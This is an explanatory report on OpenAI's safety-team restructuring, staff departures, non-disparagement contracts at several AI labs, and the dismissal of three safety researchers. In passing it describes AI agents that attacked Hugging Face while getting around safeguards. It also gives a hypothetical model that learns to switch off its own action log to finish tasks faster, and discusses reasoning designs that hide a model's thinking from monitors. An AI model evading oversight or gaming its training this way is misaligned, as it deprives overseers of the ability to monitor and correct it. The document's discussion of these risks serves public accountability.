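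The two accounts agree that the work continues, with different people in charge of different risks, and that Scandinaro no longer leads it. Constantin also found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. That would depend on whether they share a budget and a plan, and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for all the work. OpenAI's statement gives none of this information, and the Financial Times relied at least partly on unnamed sources.

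Part of the change may also predate the report. In April 2025, after an earlier head of Preparedness had moved to another job, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the work was already spread across several teams. But OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness, so the team had a head again for about six months before the arrangement that caused the dispute. Scandinaro now works on the implications of self-improving AI systems, according to O'Brien in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*.

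Constantin observes that no single team now looks at all the risks together, which matters more than whether the change is called a dissolution or a merger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined hacking, long-range autonomy and the ability to get around safeguards. A cybersecurity lead might examine only the hacking and a colleague only the autonomy, so neither would study the combination. Jain could make sure that somebody does, but she is also responsible for the rest of the safety work.

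Mądry, who left OpenAI in May 2026, announced his return on 19 October, writing that the safety challenges of more capable AI now had to become a central priority. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he will work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki, quoted in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), said the work concerns the pace of AI progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy. Mądry's return gives OpenAI an experienced safety leader close to the top of the company, but it doesn't restore the post he once held or show which account of Preparedness was right.

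### Embedded or dedicated?

Embedded safety work means putting safety staff inside the teams that build models and products. A dedicated safety team has its own head, staff and budget.

Suppose a model learns during training to switch off the log of its actions because tasks finish sooner that way. A safety researcher who sits with the training engineers might notice this in the second week and have the reward changed the same afternoon. A separate team might receive the model two months later, find the same behaviour, write a report and ask for retraining. By then the repair is expensive, and the engineers hear about the fault from people they don't know. The embedded researcher also knows which parts of the training were improvised, which an outsider might never think to test, and doesn't depend on a handover in which such details could be lost.

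Embedding a researcher has a weakness too, because her manager wants the training run to finish on Friday, writes her performance review and may decide whether she is promoted. If she objects every month, her colleagues may start to see her as the person who makes them late. In a dedicated team, objecting is part of the job. Her manager there is supposed to ask what she found, and somebody of equal rank can take her side in a dispute with the engineers.

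A dedicated team also makes shortages easier to see. Because the Superalignment team made its own requests for computing power, Kahn's sources could describe how often OpenAI's leaders refused them. If the same 25 people had worked in five research groups, each group leader could have put product experiments first, and nobody would have had a figure for the total shortage.

However, a separate team can be independent and still have no influence, particularly if the people building the models think of it as a group that writes reports. Superalignment had a famous leader, a clear task and a public promise of resources, which are supposed to protect a dedicated team. It still didn't get the chips it was promised, and Jan Leike complained that it had too little say. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person at OpenAI with a safety-focused role "who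 was empowered at all".

The two arrangements suit different tasks. People who design training or correct a model's bad behavior benefit from working beside the engineers. People who decide whether a model has passed need more distance from the engineers, so that they aren't judging their own work. A company could embed most of its safety staff and still keep a small central group that chooses the final tests, looks at combinations of risks and reports to someone without a launch target. OpenAI's present structure might come close to this if Jain's leads control their own tests and she can take a disagreement to someone above Glaese, but neither condition has been publicly established.

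### How to tell integration from a cut

Integrating safety work into other teams should give safety staff more influence without reducing their time for that work, whereas cutting the work will reduce their time or authority even if their titles stay the same. An outside auditor could check several differences between the two.

The reporting line is the easiest thing to check, but it settles little by itself. A head of safety who has moved closer to the training decisions should attend more of the meetings where leaders make them, and should still be able to reach the board without her manager's permission. At OpenAI, Jain reports to Glaese, who now leads both research and safety. Glaese's background in alignment is reassuring, but she has to weigh a faster training run against a longer test. A record of cases in which the two conflicted, and of what she decided, would help.

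Headcount is more informative, provided someone counts it both on the day of the merger and six months later. Suppose all 40 members of a dedicated safety team move to other groups. Six months later, 8 have left without being replaced, and the other 32 spend an average of three fifths of their time on safety. The company can say it dismissed nobody, but it now has the equivalent of about 19 full-time safety staff. If the team had really been integrated, that number would have stayed near 40, or risen as the engineers around them took on some of the work. For OpenAI's merger, the six-month count would be due in January 2027.

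The effects of reorganizing a safety team can take time to become clear, as they did with Microsoft's ethics and society team. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people. In 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other groups, arguing that more of the work should happen within product teams. An observer at the time could reasonably have called this integration. But in March 2023 the company laid off the roughly seven people who remained. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI but no longer had the team that had helped designers apply the rules.

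An auditor could also list the tests that the old team ran and check which ones the company still runs, on which models, and for how long. OpenAI's record is mixed. Its extensive tests of GPT-6 Astra, published less than two months after the merger, suggest that testing did not collapse, although staff may have designed many of them before July. But in April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework and dropped an earlier promise to test versions of a model specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Obsolete reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update in general but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Neither change required a team to be closed or merged, so an auditor would have to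 compare the tests directly rather than infer them from the organisation chart.

The power to delay is the hardest sign to fake, because delays cost money. OpenAI paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after the merger, so safety concerns could still stop work. But both decisions followed the attack on Hugging Face. Stronger evidence would be a case in which Jain asked for more time and got it even though the research leaders disagreed.

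Apollo Research may supply some of the missing evidence. It has promised two reports on OpenAI, one of which will cover evaluations, use inside the company and whether monitors could detect subversion, according to Mowshowitz. That report could show how good the tests are, but not necessarily whether the safety staff who run them have lost colleagues or authority.

Other companies could easily merge a safety team without it being reported, and xAI and Google DeepMind publish little about how they divide their safety staff. Around the beginning of 2026, three people who had worked on safety at xAI announced that they were leaving, which would be a serious loss for a small team if nobody replaced them. Anthropic's best-known staffing change that year was to move about 150 engineers into security and related work.

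### The cost of turnover

OpenAI's Preparedness team has had at least three heads. Mądry led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to a research job on AI reasoning. Palazzolo reported the move at the time in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him and stayed for about eight months, then chose to become an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare projects. Scandinaro stayed for about six months. If a new head needs three months to learn the job, a team whose heads each stay for eight months has an experienced leader for only five of every eight months, even if each successor starts the day after the last head leaves.

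The old test reports don't contain everything a successor needs to know. Her predecessor may have known that one test gives unreliable scores, or that a particular engineer always underestimates how long a repair will take. He may also have accepted a weak monitor in March because the head of product promised a better one by June. If he leaves in April and nobody wrote the promise down, she won't know to ask for the better monitor, and the company can break its commitment without anyone deciding to.

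An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so scattered that "I could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it. This is one person's recollection, but frequent leadership changes would make such a problem worse.

The groups that oversee the safety teams have also had turnover. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included five senior employees who were not on the board. Less than a year later, only two of them, Pachocki and the security chief Matt Knight, still held the same or similar jobs. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in spring 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for major launches, resigned in early October.

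Some turnover is healthy, because a person who chose a test may be slow to admit that it no longer works, and a long-serving head can become too friendly with the engineers she is supposed to check. OpenAI gave a similar reason for the one-year terms on its Safety Advisory Group, saying it wanted to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. But a planned rotation leaves time for a handover, and the former chair is still at the company to answer her successor's questions. When Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal all left within a few weeks, they took with them much of the knowledge that might have helped fill the gaps.

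### Why a resignation alone proves little

A departure from an AI lab isn't necessarily a protest about safety. Judging by his public statements, Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the economy. He returned five months later.

The safety departures also need to be compared with the summer's other departures, because they need no special explanation if safety and commercial leaders leave at similar rates. OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy in about a month, and none of them worked mainly on safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes one source who saw the wider changes as an overdue removal of weak leaders, and attributes them more to strategy than to the usual competition for talent. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI had also just completed a share buyback worth nearly $7 billion,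 which may have helped some people afford to leave.

A single resignation should change people's minds only a little, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the head of safety has a 50 per cent chance of leaving in a given year if the company is neglecting safety, and a 35 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who thought neglect as likely as not should raise her estimate to only about 59 per cent after the resignation. The evidence is stronger if the person leaves and publicly gives neglect as the reason. If the chance of that is 20 per cent under neglect and 4 per cent without it, her estimate should rise from 50 to about 83 per cent. The second pair of figures assumes that people seldom make such accusations without cause.

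Leike's complaint about computing power is of this stronger kind because he named a particular shortage and other people later confirmed it. Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, which argued that OpenAI's culture was broken, deserves attention because he had led the work on the safety reports. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. But he had worked on pre-training, so his departure doesn't reduce the number of safety staff, and he may have known less about how the safety teams worked.

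Several resignations in a row can share one cause, so they aren't always separate pieces of evidence. Five people may leave after a reorganisation because of the same new manager. A count of who remains is usually more useful. Fortune's report that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff relied on such a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought about 16 of some 30 people remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. Kokotajlo had himself resigned in protest, and his count doesn't include anyone OpenAI hired to replace those who left. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing its own figures.

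## What have AI companies' contracts forbidden staff to say?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. Anthropic put similar promises into some severance agreements, and Google DeepMind put one into contracts for staff in Britain. All three companies have since backed down to different degrees, and some people may still be bound by the old terms.

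| Company | When staff met the clause | What refusing could cost | Was the clause secret? | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On leaving | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Yes | Dropped it from standard exit papers in May 2024 and released most former staff |
| Anthropic | In severance agreements and some contracts outside the US | Severance pay, for those offered it | In at least some cases | Began removing it in June 2024 and promised not to use it against safety concerns |
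| Google DeepMind | In contracts for some UK staff | Not known | Not as far as is known | Ended the ban after employment for new hires, and promised not to enforce it against leavers |

The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* reports that a majority of private employers in the United States use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI's agreements were unusual because of what the company could take from people who refused to sign.

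### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI's exit papers forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Five days later, a second Vox article reproduced some of the documents.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company. Under that company's founding documents, employees who left would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is an agreement to give up any legal claims against an employer. Employees who noticed this condition when they joined could reasonably have expected to promise not to sue when they left, but OpenAI's release required much more than that.

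The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) quotes the main terms of OpenAI's agreement with departing employees. They promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about the company in a manner calculated to harm its reputation. Unlike defamation, disparagement can consist of true statements. Employees also promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might suffer if they broke these promises.

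According to Piper, a former employee who signed the agreement and later broke it could still lose all her vested equity. She therefore had a reason to keep quiet for as long as she held the shares.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the holding company's documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a representative refused. Another employee asked for two more weeks and received an email saying that not signing "could impact your equity". A week isn't long to find an employment lawyer and have them read a complicated contract, and most people signed.

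One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI had warned that it might cancel his units, but it then told him that without a signature he could not sell them in future tender offers. The holding company's documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in these offers and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Employees tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already received, but OpenAI was asking them to make a new promise in order to keep it.

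### What refusing could cost

Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI with $2 million in vested equity. She has no plans to criticise the company but wants to remain free to do so. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that OpenAI will cancel her equity if she refuses to sign an agreement not to criticise it, her expected loss from refusing is $100,000. At a 50 per cent chance, it is $1 million.

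Even the smaller figure, $100,000, is a lot to pay for a freedom she may never use. It also understates the problem because it is an average, and she will either keep the whole $2 million or lose it all. If the equity is most of what she owns, a 1 in 20 chance of losing it may be more than she can accept. She also has no good way to estimate that chance. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but an employee leaving in early 2024 had only the contract and the emails to judge by.

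Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said publicly that refusing meant giving up equity, which Piper described as probably worth a huge sum. If OpenAI kept its later promise, he didn't lose the equity. But he expected to lose it when he refused, and few people could afford to give up that much.

Exclusion from tender offers can cost nearly as much as cancellation. Suppose OpenAI cancels nothing but shuts the researcher out of every sale until the company goes public four years later. If the share price stays the same and she values money a year from now at 10 per cent less than money today, her $2 million is worth about $1.31 million to her. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the shares become worthless before she can sell, the figure falls to about $920,000. Her expected loss is then more than $1 million,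 slightly more than from a 50 per cent chance of cancellation.

These figures are invented, and the shares could just as well rise while she waits. But unlike her colleagues who signed, she has no choice about waiting. She also can't use the shares to support herself while she looks for work at a nonprofit. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

### Why secrecy mattered

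OpenAI's agreement forbade people to reveal its terms, and according to Piper, even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, outsiders spent several days guessing why, partly because hardly anyone who had worked at OpenAI would talk. Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned, then criticized the company's priorities publicly on the day Piper's report came out.

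If the contract hadn't been secret, the public could have taken it into account when interpreting former employees' silence. Suppose ten people leave a company with serious safety problems, and each has a 30 per cent chance of saying so in public. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7 to the 10th power, or about 3 per cent. An outsider who hears nothing would have good reason to think that the problems don't exist. Now suppose a contract cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2 per cent. All ten will then stay silent about 82 per cent of the time, so their silence is almost no evidence that the company is safe, but an outsider who doesn't know about the contract will still find it reassuring.

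The restrictions also affected people whose later jobs involved assessing AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former OpenAI employees who had moved to government institutes and evaluation groups, and argued that the public couldn't trust an assessment of OpenAI from someone secretly bound not to criticise it. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, based on an incomplete list of former staff rather than a count of signatures. Several people on the original list replied that they had never signed such an agreement.

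Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed *Right to Warn*, thought the post read part of the agreement too broadly. He believed the ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships was meant to stop departing employees from stealing its business contacts, and didn't cover every act that might make the company less valuable, such as supporting regulation. His reading is probably the more natural one, but a former employee in a policy job had to guess which reading OpenAI's lawyers would choose, and the secrecy clause made it hard to ask others who had signed the agreement.

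### Altman's apology and the signatures

After Piper's first article, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources inside the company understood this as a change of policy. When asked whether it was, a company spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

Sam Altman apologised the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints. He acknowledged a provision about cancelling equity and said OpenAI should never have had it in any document. He wrote that he was embarrassed, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

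The documents made it harder to believe that Altman did not know. He had signed the holding company's founding papers on 10 April 2023, as Business Insider also reported, and his was the only name on the signature page. Those papers contained the 60-day condition and gave the company power over who could sell. Gizmodo took them as a sign that Altman did know.

The chief executive's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the clause, but he may not have read it. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and this one covered much more than departing staff. The evidence against Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, is more direct. His signature was on a separation letter that plainly told leavers they had to sign a release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the restrictive agreement itself.

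Kwon told employees in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. If so, some of OpenAI's leaders knew about the problem for weeks before the public did. The company announced a correction only after a journalist had exposed the problem. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the founding documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress they had caused but didn't directly answer.

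### Whom OpenAI released

On 22 May OpenAI went further and announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

*OpenAI Fallout*, another forum post, noted that Bloomberg had confirmed the promise, but suggested that OpenAI might write to some people and leave out well-known safety researchers, who would still be bound by the secrecy clause and couldn't complain. For a while the public evidence seemed to fit this suspicion, since only five people had openly reported their release when *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* first counted them.

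Former employees may have had a less sinister reason for not mentioning the email. One who received it wanted to say so, but then realised that it released them only from the ban on criticism. As this person read it, they still had to keep the agreement's existence secret. OpenAI gave permission to speak when asked, but others may not have thought to ask.

Piper, who had by then spoken to many former employees, was confident that OpenAI had released most of them. In a reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that about half a dozen people she had interviewed before the announcement had all since told her they were free. She also thought that OpenAI would have gained little by secretly keeping the rest bound, and that this would have been hard to hide. This is good evidence, though people still under a secret agreement are the least likely to contact a journalist.

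Piper identified two groups who might still have been bound by the clause. The first was people who had signed before 2019. They didn't always get the email, although those she knew of were released when they wrote to OpenAI's personnel department. Someone who left in 2018 and never wrote may therefore still be bound. The second group was people with mutual agreements. Piper said this included Sutskever, and she thought it likely that it also included the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. If she was right, some of the people best placed to compare the two companies' safety practices had promised not to criticise OpenAI.

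Some of the emails released the recipient from the non-disparagement clause and from a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff. Others said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is weaker because OpenAI could change its mind. A former employee who had moved to METR pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear what effect an email from OpenAI alone had.

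The May announcement did not lift the ordinary duty of confidentiality, so a tester released from the non-disparagement clause still couldn't reveal that her team had asked for a delay. The former employee at METR thought that confidentiality had limited criticism of AI companies more than the clause had, because anything a person has seen only at work is confidential.

OpenAI's promise about sales was also incomplete. Its spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company didn't expect this to change. That covers people who leave for a competitor, but it doesn't rule out excluding someone who criticises OpenAI or refuses to sign.

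### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's own contracts soon attracted attention because its founders had left OpenAI and presented their company as the more safety-minded of the two. In mid-2024 a contributor to the forum LessWrong, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise.

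Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied on the forum that Anthropic had never tied such promises to vested equity, but had routinely included "standard non-disparagement terms" in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had decided that these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

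McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee who had signed one when he left in 2022 objected that his had very explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic released the former employee from his agreement completely, and he thought the company hadn't behaved all that badly.

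He had a point, because a severance agreement gives the employee something new. A person who refuses one keeps all her shares and loses perhaps a few months' pay that she hadn't earned. The employer also has some reason to offer one, because a dismissed employee can tell her side of the story in public, while the company often can't answer without revealing private information about her or her colleagues. Lawyers therefore routinely put these clauses into severance agreements, and an executive may not notice them.

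That defence justifies the clause better than it justifies keeping the clause secret. A company can protect itself from a bitter former employee without hiding that it has paid for her silence. If people know about the payment, they can at least take it into account.

Staff who wanted to check could easily have looked only at their employment contracts, which can't show what a company will ask them to sign when they leave. A current Anthropic employee reported that he had read his contract carefully and found no such clause. But at both Anthropic and OpenAI, severance terms came at the end of a job.

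Anthropic's exception for safety concerns also left some uncertainty about what counts as one. A complaint that a model had failed a test clearly does, but one that managers had misled customers about the test might not. McCandlish added that Anthropic would continue to honour its existing obligations, "e.g. from mutual agreements", so some people there may still have been bound by a clause.

### Google DeepMind's clause in Britain

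More than two years after these disputes, staff at Google DeepMind in London discovered that their contracts banned them from criticising Google for life. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked there for three years, resigned in October 2026 over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that she told the BBC on 21 October that "in principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life".

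On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, which are legally protected reports of wrongdoing or danger. Kirsch had complained to Google about it in a formal disclosure in September, but he said nothing changed. He also wrote that staff were scared to speak out about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

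Other British employees then checked their own contracts, and some found the same ban. The Washington Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked to remain anonymous. The contract set no expiry date for the obligation, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Dozens of staff joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one of the two employees told the Post that speaking out was often "the only way that people find out" about harms from AI.

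Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires to remove the part that applied after employment. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns and its rules against retaliation.

The change for new hires doesn't help anyone who had already signed. Those people have been there longer, so they probably know more about how Google DeepMind tests and releases its models than someone who joined in November. Neither step lifts the ban on criticism during employment. According to IBTimes UK, Google did not say in its statement whether it would amend existing contracts. The employees want that amendment because it would give them legal certainty.

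The promise not to enforce the term has the same weakness as some of OpenAI's emails. Spider's Web notes that promising not to use a term is different from deleting it from a signed contract. A new head of legal affairs could decide to enforce the term in 2030. By then, the author of a critical book might have left Google years earlier and be unable to find the executive's message containing the promise.

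In Google's defence, the same article fairly points out that an employee who criticises her employer isn't necessarily impartial, and that she may misjudge a risk or know only part of the story. But Google can reply to such criticism, and has far more means of doing so than any former engineer. Google can also go to court if the criticism is false and damaging. The Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) argues that employers already have the right to sue for defamation and don't need a "web of silence" as well.

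### Do such contracts suppress information?

Interviews with people who signed these contracts can show that the contracts worried them, but not how much information the contracts kept from the public. The best evidence on this comes from outside the AI industry. Starting in 2019, three US states passed laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. If NDAs had been keeping people quiet, complaints should have increased once the laws weakened them.

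Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, looked for such an increase on Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers. After the laws took effect, firms' average ratings fell by about 5 per cent (for example, from 3.5 to about 3.3 out of 5), and reviewers included more negative information. Workers also became less likely to conceal parts of their identity when they posted something negative, which suggests that they were less afraid of punishment. Work-related complaints to federal agencies rose too, which matters more for public safety than lower ratings because an agency can investigate.

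The news media also seem to have learned more. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared firms affected by such state laws with firms that weren't. Business news about the affected firms increased, especially articles on legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and its tone became significantly more negative. Share prices also reacted more strongly to these articles, so investors apparently found something new in them. The increase in coverage was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. Frontier AI companies have the visibility, though some are much smaller than the firms that usually attract business reporters.

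Neither study shows how much AI companies' contracts have kept from the public. The state laws dealt with unlawful conduct, while many worries about AI concern legal decisions, such as releasing a model after a week of tests. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues note, so some of the extra complaints may have come from people who felt safer in their jobs. And the workers in these studies mostly didn't stand to lose millions of dollars by speaking. OpenAI's clause may have had a larger effect for that reason, or a smaller one if its well-paid researchers could more easily afford lawyers.

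More negative information isn't necessarily more accurate, because weaker NDAs let people with grudges speak more freely as well as people with evidence. But the Financial Times cites an earlier study in which jobseekers rated reviews as more helpful when they contained more negative information.

Silence can also hurt the better employers. In the 2026 version of their study, Sockin and colleagues argue that when workers everywhere are afraid to share bad news, a good company has trouble showing that it is different. If former employees of every AI company say only pleasant things, a researcher who cares about safety can't tell which company takes safety seriously, and the careful company loses an advantage in hiring. That company would gain from a rule banning such clauses at every AI company, and it can also gain something by dropping its own clause first.

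### When a clause would not hold up in court

Some of these clauses may have had no legal force. British law, for instance, overrides contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a discussion on another forum, one commenter argued that OpenAI's agreement failed under general principles of contract law, because a company can't impose unexpected new terms without offering something new in return. The commenter relied on press reports without having seen the contract, and conceded that Californian law might differ.

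An employee has to decide whether to speak before any judge has ruled. Suppose a former researcher thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that the company will sue her over a critical article, and is sure she would win. If she would have to spend $400,000 on her defence and couldn't recover it, the expected cost of the article is $8,000, and she would earn nothing by publishing it. She might also have to spend months on the case and explain it to her next employer. Many people would not write the article, especially if they hoped somebody else would.

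Companies have reasons not to sue, including the risk of bad publicity. The former OpenAI employee at METR thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be completely against OpenAI's interests. This person had assumed that the clause didn't cover fair, factual criticism, and couldn't remember ever worrying about financial penalties. But a clause can influence a conscientious person even if no court would enforce it. Having signed still had some influence on this person, who wanted a reputation for keeping promises, partly so that AI companies would trust METR's staff with confidential information.

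Liguori and Kirsch criticised Google by name while the lifelong ban still applied to them, so such a clause doesn't silence everyone. It probably has more effect on people with less money, a visa that depends on their employer, or a concern they are only 60 per cent sure about. Those uncertain concerns are often worth hearing early, when the company can still investigate them with little effort.

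Whether a court would enforce a non-disparagement clause matters less when former employees hold equity, because the company can leave a critic out of a tender offer without going to court. She would then have to sue, pay her own lawyers and prove that her criticism was the reason, all while her savings were tied up in the company's shares. A promise to delete non-disparagement clauses therefore protects former employees much better if the company also gives up its discretion over who may sell.

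At Google, whose shares trade publicly, the remaining dispute is mostly about the contract's wording. One DeepMind employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and told The Washington Post that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". That may be unfair to whoever drafted it, since lawyers often copy old terms into new contracts. But if Google doesn't intend to use the clause against people who leave, it would lose very little by deleting it from contracts already signed.

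## What discourages staff from speaking when no contract forbids it?

An employee whose contract lets her criticise her company may still keep quiet because she thinks she could lose her job for speaking. That fear became a public issue in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while Korbak and Balesni believe their safety work was the real reason. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter.

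### Why the three talked to outsiders

Before joining OpenAI, the three researchers helped start a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for misconduct. They and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta argued that developers should preserve this way of seeing how a model makes decisions.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work at OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they published after their dismissal. Korbak investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and was METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of the same investigation and tested models for misaligned behaviour. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work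 can catch up.

Much of this work required them to talk to people outside OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

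Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that he had discussed this proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he had removed company secrets before sending it. The Journal's account, which Hindustan Times reprinted (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*), is the most detailed so far, but it relies heavily on the three researchers.

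### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff that it was looking for the source.

OpenAI's security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the first three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of these chats were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Journal first reported this on 1 October.

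Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face records, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The three researchers also deny being its source. They wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for designs that nobody can monitor, so they had no motive to leak.

OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says managers told him he had communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels", but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says they told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

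Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove her access nearly a year before her dismissal, but the IT department never did, and the executive's messages kept arriving in the same inbox as her own. In September, by her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive within minutes and shared its contents with nobody. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

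The three addressed their letter of 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reprints their statement in full. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its rules more than once,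 and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator.

### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation in which Signal came up, and that Wang had access to an executive's email, but they disagree about almost everything else.

| Question | OpenAI's answer | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | Yes, more than once | No, they followed the rules and working habits of the time |
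| Did they give secrets to outsiders? | They mishandled sensitive information; OpenAI hasn't said what it was or who received it | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Was Signal a reason? | Staff had no approval to use it, but it wasn't the only reason | Korbak and Balesni say that leaders cited their disappearing messages |
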